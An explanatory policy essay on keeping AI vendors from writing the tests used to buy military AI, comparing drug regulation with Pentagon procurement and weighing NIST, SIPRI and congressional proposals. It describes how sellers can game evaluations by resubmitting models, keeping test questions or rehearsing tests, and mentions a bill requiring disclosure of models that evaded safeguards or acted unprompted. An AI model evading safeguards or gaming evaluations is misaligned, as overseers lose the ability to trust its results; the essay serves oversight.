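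The council's work has clear benefits. Less repeated testing means fewer patients and animals in unnecessary experiments, and company scientists know which requirements are practical. The council has also made rules that restrict companies, even with their scientists taking part. Its 2000 guideline on choosing a comparator warns against several of the tricks described above, including giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose, testing it on patients it has already failed to help, and choosing an outcome that favours the company's drug.

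The first objection to the council is that companies take part from the start of drafting, while patients and independent researchers have mostly had to wait for the public comment stage. Until a reorganisation in 2015, the drug industry's international federation also housed the council's secretariat.

Harmonising different requirements can also mean relaxing the strictest. In 1991 the council's members agreed to cut the longest standard toxicity studies in rodents from 12 months to six. The experts reasoned that the second six months rarely revealed anything important. The change spared animals, but it also saved companies time and money. University researchers, by contrast, have complained that the council's guideline on running trials demands too much, creating paperwork that is manageable for a large company but not for a hospital.

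The council resembles the joint aviation committee in which Thales and Airbus staff work beside regulators. In both, a regulator with its own experts can reject a draft guideline, and can later reject a product even if the company followed the guideline. Companies' influence is easier to tolerate under those conditions than when a buyer needs the product too urgently to refuse it.

### Is a defence ministry like a drug regulator?

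| | FDA | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Does it buy the product? | No | Yes |
| Can it refuse? | Yes, and the company then cannot sell the drug in the United States | It can decline to buy, but its operational test office cannot block a purchase |
| What does it see of the maker's tests? | Plans, results and raw data for trials that support an application | Whatever the contract provides |
| Who runs the decisive test? | Usually the company | For a major weapon, usually a military test agency |
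| What can outsiders read? | Reviews of approved drugs, with gaps | Some reports, while many results stay secret |

The FDA gains nothing when a drug sells well, and it has no patients of its own waiting for the drug. The Pentagon buys and uses the weapons it judges, so it has reasons to want a good result, as the Army did with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Pentagon's closest equivalent to a drug regulator is its operational test office, which the defense secretary can overrule.

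The FDA's access to data is probably the most important difference. Without its files, Turner and colleagues could not have found that nearly a third of the trials were missing from journals. A military buyer that sees only the tests a company chooses to share is like a reader who has only the journals, and may not know how many tests were run.

Secrecy makes this worse for military AI. An army has good reason to hide where its software fails, because an enemy could exploit the weakness, a risk that does not arise with drug trials. But secrecy also keeps other buyers and independent researchers from noticing when a product's failures go unreported. An official with the right clearance could still compare all the results, so a complete record is worth keeping even if access to it must be restricted.

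The FDA is an imperfect model. Fees from drug companies pay for much of its review work. It approved all 12 of the older antidepressants although about half their trials had not succeeded, because it looks for enough convincing trials rather than success in every one. Its openness is also limited. The FDA files requested for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), which covered six antidepressants, lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of them unsuccessful. Most of the trials in Oostrom's study took place after the drug's approval, when a company no longer needs the FDA's permission to start selling it.

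The Pentagon has one advantage over the FDA, which mostly reviews trials that companies have run. The military can test a product on its own range with its own soldiers, as the Army did with the headset at Fort Bragg, so it can rely less on the maker's data. It can lose this advantage by cancelling the trial, as the Army did with the headset's last version, or by using a purchasing route that doesn't require one.

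The size of the bias in medicine cannot be applied to military AI. A drug stays the same from trial to trial, but an AI company may change its model between tests, and enemies adapt in a way that depression does not. The ratio for military AI could be higher than Cochrane's 1.27, because failures are easier to hide, or lower, because the buyer can try the product itself. The mechanisms behind the bias carry over more easily, because weak opponents, badly configured rivals, switched outcomes and missing failures do not depend on anything specific to medicine.

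## Could the tests be written without the sellers, and what would that take?

Armed forces can try out a product on their own ranges with their own troops. But the companies that sell AI have much of the knowledge needed to write a good test of it, so a military that excluded them would have to find that knowledge elsewhere.

### The case for involving companies

Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to Stanford University figures in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024. They employ most of the engineers who know how the newest models fail, and they own most of the computing power needed to build and run the largest models.

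Products also change faster than official guidance. Goussac and Boulanin report in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. The joint aviation committee has been working on its machine learning standard since 2019. The Stanford researchers found that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months; at that rate, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in seven years. Officials who wrote a test without talking to developers could easily design it for a kind of model that nobody uses any more.

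Testers who work without the maker may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company designs a planning agent to draft a route, look up fuel figures in a database and then correct its draft. Army testers don't know this, so they ask for a finished plan in a single reply, without the database. The agent gets the fuel wrong in half its plans, and the Army rejects it. Used as designed, it would get the fuel wrong in only one plan in 20 and would be useful to the Army.

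Companies also argue that cumbersome requirements keep technology firms out of defence. The argument is partly self-interested, but a military with fewer bidders has fewer products to compare, and a rival's result is one of the best checks on a seller's claims. Some militaries are considering buying "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating a model through a cloud platform. Testers would then need regular contact with the supplier, because the model could change after they had approved it.

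These are good reasons to ask companies how their products work, let them configure those products for a test, and listen when they say a test makes no sense, but not to let them set the pass mark. The number of missed missile launchers that a commander can tolerate depends on the battle, and the Army knows more about that than a software company does. A company also doesn't need to see the final test questions to explain how to set up its product.

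### What SIPRI recommends

In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states must "maintain or oversee an independent capacity to test supplier claims". Their argument starts from the principles for military AI that the United States, Britain, France, Japan and NATO have already adopted. A government cannot know whether a system is reliable, for example, unless its own experts or outside evaluators it trusts test it rigorously.

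Goussac and Boulanin do not want governments to shut companies out. They think close discussion with suppliers can make a military explain why it needs AI and whether something simpler would do. But they warn that such collaboration could also let industry shape military requirements.

They also recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. The European white paper and the Pentagon's ethical principles leave out these details. Companies could then design products to meet the published requirements, and outsiders would notice if a government later lowered a threshold for a favoured product. However, armies would have to keep some thresholds secret from their enemies.

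The SIPRI report draws on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop. It makes a good case that governments cannot keep their promises without independent testing, but it does not measure how many more faults independent testers find. It also does not explain what makes an outside evaluator trustworthy, and several obvious candidates have interests of their own.

### Who could judge instead?

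| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Strong on combat, often weaker on new AI | Nothing to sell, but their service may want the product | Slow to recruit, fast once in place | Permanent staff and ranges |
| Federally funded research centres | Strong on test methods, good on AI | Few commercial interests, but they depend on government customers | Moderate | Expensive experts, shared between programmes |
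| QinetiQ | Strong on ranges and weapons trials | Sells products to the ministry whose ranges it runs | Fast, because ranges and staff exist | A long contract that would be hard to replace |
| Testing firms that may not sell AI | Strong on AI, weak on combat | Good, if the government chooses and pays them | Fast for software | Fees have to make up for lost sales |
| Mixed committees | Broad | Depends on who can afford to attend | Years | Low for government, because employers pay their members |

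The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that outside vendors are unlikely to fully reproduce the military's knowledge of its missions, classified threats and unusual cases, which gives government testers an advantage. But the Army agency that passed the Sergeant York had this knowledge too. Testers also need to report to someone other than the service that wants the weapon, which is the purpose of the Pentagon's operational test office.

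Ukraine partly relies on its combat units to judge products, which is a faster form of government evaluation. Brave1, a state innovation programme, runs an online market where units can directly buy more than 1,000 products, including drones and surveillance software. Soldiers who depend on a drone have no reason to overrate it, and they quickly find out whether it can fly through jamming. However, a single unit sees only its own results, and may use a product for months without encountering a rare fault, such as mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier.

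Federally funded research centres have few products to protect, but they depend on contracts from government offices, some of which run the programmes that the centres assess. Officials can also halt their work, as they did in 2025 when they stopped the operational test office's contractor support.

In Britain, QinetiQ runs many of the defence ministry's test ranges. The company came out of the ministry's research agency in 2001 and has operated the ranges under a long-term contract since 2003. It also sells robots, target drones and other equipment. It helped develop DragonFire, a laser weapon that the ministry has fired at its Hebrides range, which QinetiQ runs. QinetiQ therefore has a conflict of interest, though this is not evidence that anybody biased the trial. The ministry can limit the problem by having its own laboratory set the criteria and analyse the results while QinetiQ supplies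 the range, the radars and the safety staff. A rival that tests there may still have to reveal its product's faults to a competitor.

Britain is also trying a mixed arrangement for AI. In November 2025 the ministry's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which it developed with a British AI company, Advai. The Arena compares models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Although Advai built much of the system, the ministry can keep control of the standard if its own staff choose the tasks and scoring rules and Advai sells nothing that competes there.

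A firm barred from selling AI would avoid Scale AI's conflict of interest, because it would have no product of its own to favour. It could still go easy on sellers if they chose and paid their own tester, because a firm that failed too many products would lose business to a more lenient one. The government should therefore choose the tester and pay the bill. The fees would have to be attractive, because few companies with Scale's skills would give up sales to the Pentagon for occasional testing work.

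Mixed committees suit shared methods, such as how to describe a dataset, but are too slow to write a test for next month's model.

None of these judges is best in every respect, so it makes sense to divide the work. For the vehicle finder, Army analysts could set the pass mark and film the test scenes, a research centre or testing firm could build and run the test, and the seller could configure the software. The seller could also object to the method in writing, so anyone reviewing the result could see what the seller asked for and what the testers changed.

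### Test data that the seller never sees

In July 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, began a programme called AI Technology Evaluation that shows how a government could hold test data. Outside "data providers" supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Companies and researchers submit models, and NIST runs them in a sealed-off environment, using the same data, metrics and scoring for all. According to NIST (2026), a public leaderboard will name each model and show its scores with their uncertainty.

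The programme is voluntary and still tiny. It started with results from one model on three tests, which NIST's *FAQs* list as quantum dots, genomics and events in video. NIST plans to expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but has not promised any dates. It intends to protect sensitive data, but only if they are unclassified. The Army could perhaps give NIST video of ordinary trucks, but it would need its own version of the programme for a classified sensor's footage of enemy missile launchers.

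Even if the test data is secret, a seller can pass by luck if it tries often enough. Suppose a test contains 400 vehicles and the pass mark is 83 per cent. A model that would find 80 per cent of vehicles in the long run has about a 7 per cent chance of passing. If the company submits 20 equally good versions and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 77 per cent (1 − 0.93²⁰). In practice the versions would tend to miss the same vehicles, so the chance would be lower, but the best score would still overstate how well the model performs. Testers can limit the number of attempts, publish all of them, or keep a fresh set of scenes for the final decision.

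If a model is tested on its maker's servers, the company could keep a copy of every question. To keep the questions secret, the government has to run the model on machines the company cannot see into. For the largest models, this requires expensive hardware and the company's consent.

A company might also supply the data. NIST opens both sides of its programme to anyone who accepts its rules, and some companies sell training data as well as models. A dataset from such a company could resemble the material it used to train its own model, even if no question appears in both. NIST or the Army could reduce this risk by taking data from several providers and comparing each model's results across them.

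NIST warns against expecting scores on its few tests to carry over to new data and tasks, and says it does not endorse products. Companies will probably still advertise a high place on the leaderboard.

### Access to the evidence

If the government had rights to a product's data and simulator, testers could look for faults that a score does not reveal. The government's access depends partly on who paid for development, according to the April 2026 audit. A company can therefore pay to develop the most important component itself and restrict access to it, as Lockheed Martin said it had done with parts of its F-35 simulator.

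The Pentagon has the most bargaining power before it signs the first contract, because it can still buy something else. Government-wide guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to include terms on data, intellectual property and dependence on one vendor when they buy AI, but it does not cover AI in national security systems, which include most weapons. Under an other transaction agreement, officials have to negotiate such terms themselves.

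A seller can also meet the terms of the contract and still frustrate the testers by handing over a copy of the simulator that is already out of date, or files that only its own software can open. A better contract would require a working copy with each new version of the product and make payment depend on the testers running it without the company's help.

### Criteria fixed before the test

Officials can stop a seller, or their own service, from moving the pass mark after a test by recording it before anybody sees a result. The record would give the software version, the metric, the pass mark and the rules for discarding a trial. Somebody outside the programme office should keep it. With such a record, the Army could still have argued that the Sergeant York's eight-second requirement was unrealistic, but it would have had to explain why it had not noticed earlier. Experience with drug trials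 suggests, but does not prove, that such records help.

The record does not fix a criterion that was too easy from the start. A seller that expects to be held to a number will try to influence it, or leave a word such as "detection" vague enough to argue about later. It can also rehearse the whole test privately and agree to the official one only when its product is ready. That is harmless if the product has improved, but not if the company has only learned how to pass the test.

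Sometimes the buyer has set no criteria at all. The April audit contrasts purchases in which an agency sets out what it needs with those in which a vendor introduces an AI product or feature. In one vendor-led case, the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the seller added a chatbot that nobody had specified. This can bring new features quickly, but GAO warns that an agency without contract terms for AI runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and of models becoming less reliable over time. A military unit could avoid the worst of these problems by writing a short list of criteria before it switches on a new feature.

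### Disclosure and bans on selling

The easiest safeguard is to publish who wrote each test. A single page could list the people who chose the data, wrote the scoring rule and proposed the pass mark, along with their employers, clients and shareholdings. The Pentagon could include this page in every test plan without waiting for Congress.

A seller can avoid a simple disclosure rule by working through others. It can fund a university laboratory whose researchers list only the university, or ask a friendly committee member to propose its wording. The disclosure form should therefore cover recent funding as well as current jobs, and the drafting record should show who asked for each change. Even full disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The foreign policy benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI lists its authors' employers, but outsiders still can't check most of the questions.

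A ban would remove more of the conflict. US law already bars a company from setting the criteria for the operational test of a major weapon it helped build, but not from setting them for a rival's weapon. A wider rule could bar a company that helps write a test from selling that type of product to the military for, say, three years, whichever purchasing route the military uses.

Companies would look for ways around such a ban. An owner could split a company in two, with one half writing tests and the other selling products. A company could supply its model inside a partner's product, or publish a benchmark unpaid and wait for the Army to adopt it. It could also dispute what counts as a "type of product", since software that plans routes also does logistics. To work, the ban would have to cover parent companies and subcontractors, and apply when an official adopts a test as well as when a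 company writes one.

The ban could also lead companies that expect large sales to refuse to help with tests, and the military would then lose the help of the engineers who best understand the product. The ban should therefore cover only writing the criteria and scoring the results, leaving companies free to answer questions and to criticise a draft in public.

### Reports to legislators

Congress controls the money, so it can respond to a frank report by forcing a change even when the Pentagon would prefer to continue. A seller has little direct control over the report, but a programme office that wants the product can word it favourably, as the Army did with the Sergeant York's reliability test, and can classify the embarrassing parts.

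Another difficulty is the number of reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress, which rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said AI could draft a report in five hours instead of 200. That would free staff for better work, including testing. But if officials let a model draft the report on a company's AI, the model might come from the same company, and a fluent summary could hide a failure that a tester would have put in the first line. Congress could ask for the scores themselves, in a standard table with the pass mark beside each one, which would be harder to soften and quicker to read.

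### How much capacity does the Pentagon have?

Nearly all these safeguards need officials who understand AI, but the CDAO's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO for the October audit that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being restructured. A 2023 memorandum authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

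A 2022 plan set the Pentagon 64 tasks for putting its ethical principles into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter that says how often it should meet. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write one and to deal with the division's staffing.

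The auditors also asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services and two intelligence agencies, about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports these answers:

| Question about the chosen system | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | 6 | 4 | – |
| Would anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 | – | 3 |

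Four of the ten also said that none of the system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Testers who checked such a system only against its requirements would not be checking it against the principles. The Air Force said that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Marine Corps said that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. Ten cases are too few to show how common these problems are, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025.

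Besides the division, the Pentagon can draw on the expertise of the services' own test agencies. But the operational test office has shrunk, and GAO found in an earlier audit that the Pentagon had not fully identified its AI workforce. It is hard to plan independent testing without knowing how many people could do it.

If each of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI needed four weeks of one tester's time for every new version, testing one version a year would take about 33 full-time testers (378 × 4 ÷ 46 working weeks). Testing a new version every month would take nearly 400. The Pentagon could easily employ 33 testers, but to keep up with monthly versions it would have to automate much of the testing, or reserve full tests for the most dangerous uses and for updates that change how a system behaves. CDAO officials believe the true number of uses is higher than 378.

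A modest start would take little money by Pentagon standards. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, partly to recruit specialists and build military benchmarks. It suggests taking some of this from $500 million set aside for AI at the combatant commands, which run operations in each region. The memo also says testing an advanced model can cost millions, so $10 million would not go far if the Pentagon tried to test every leading model thoroughly.

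The April 2026 GAO audit identified an easier improvement, which is to collect lessons from past AI purchases. GAO examined 13 purchases, four of them by the Pentagon, and found that none of the four agencies involved did this systematically, so they were missing the chance to reuse good contract terms on data rights or testing. An official buying AI for the first time has to start from scratch, while a company that sells to many offices knows what each has accepted. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. A shared file of contract clauses would need no new law and very few AI specialists.

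### Bills before Congress

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward a bill in October 2026 on the companies that supply the Pentagon's most advanced AI. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main duties. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the defense secretary would have to issue rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to:

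- describe their security practices and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned in training;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
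- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is "material".

The reporting duties Vincent describes would give testers information that they now have to bargain for. Testers could use a record of past misbehaviour to decide where to look, and a company that certified a false statement would take a risk that it does not take with a vague presentation. But the companies would only have to report, so the Pentagon would still need its own people to check what they sent. The seven-day limit starts only once a company has discovered that a problem is material, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly. A laboratory that supplied its model through another company's product might have no large deal of its own, and so might escape the duties unless the rules covered subcontractors. As of October 2026 the bill was a proposal.

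The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 was further along: in early December 2026 it had a final text but was not yet law. Its section on the operational test office's annual reports could help outsiders compare sellers' claims with official results, and its regional test hubs could give the services more places to run their own trials. If the planned repository of test resources includes for-profit facilities, as an earlier House version proposed, a service could test one company's drone at a rival's site, much as in Britain, where QinetiQ's competitors use ranges that QinetiQ runs.
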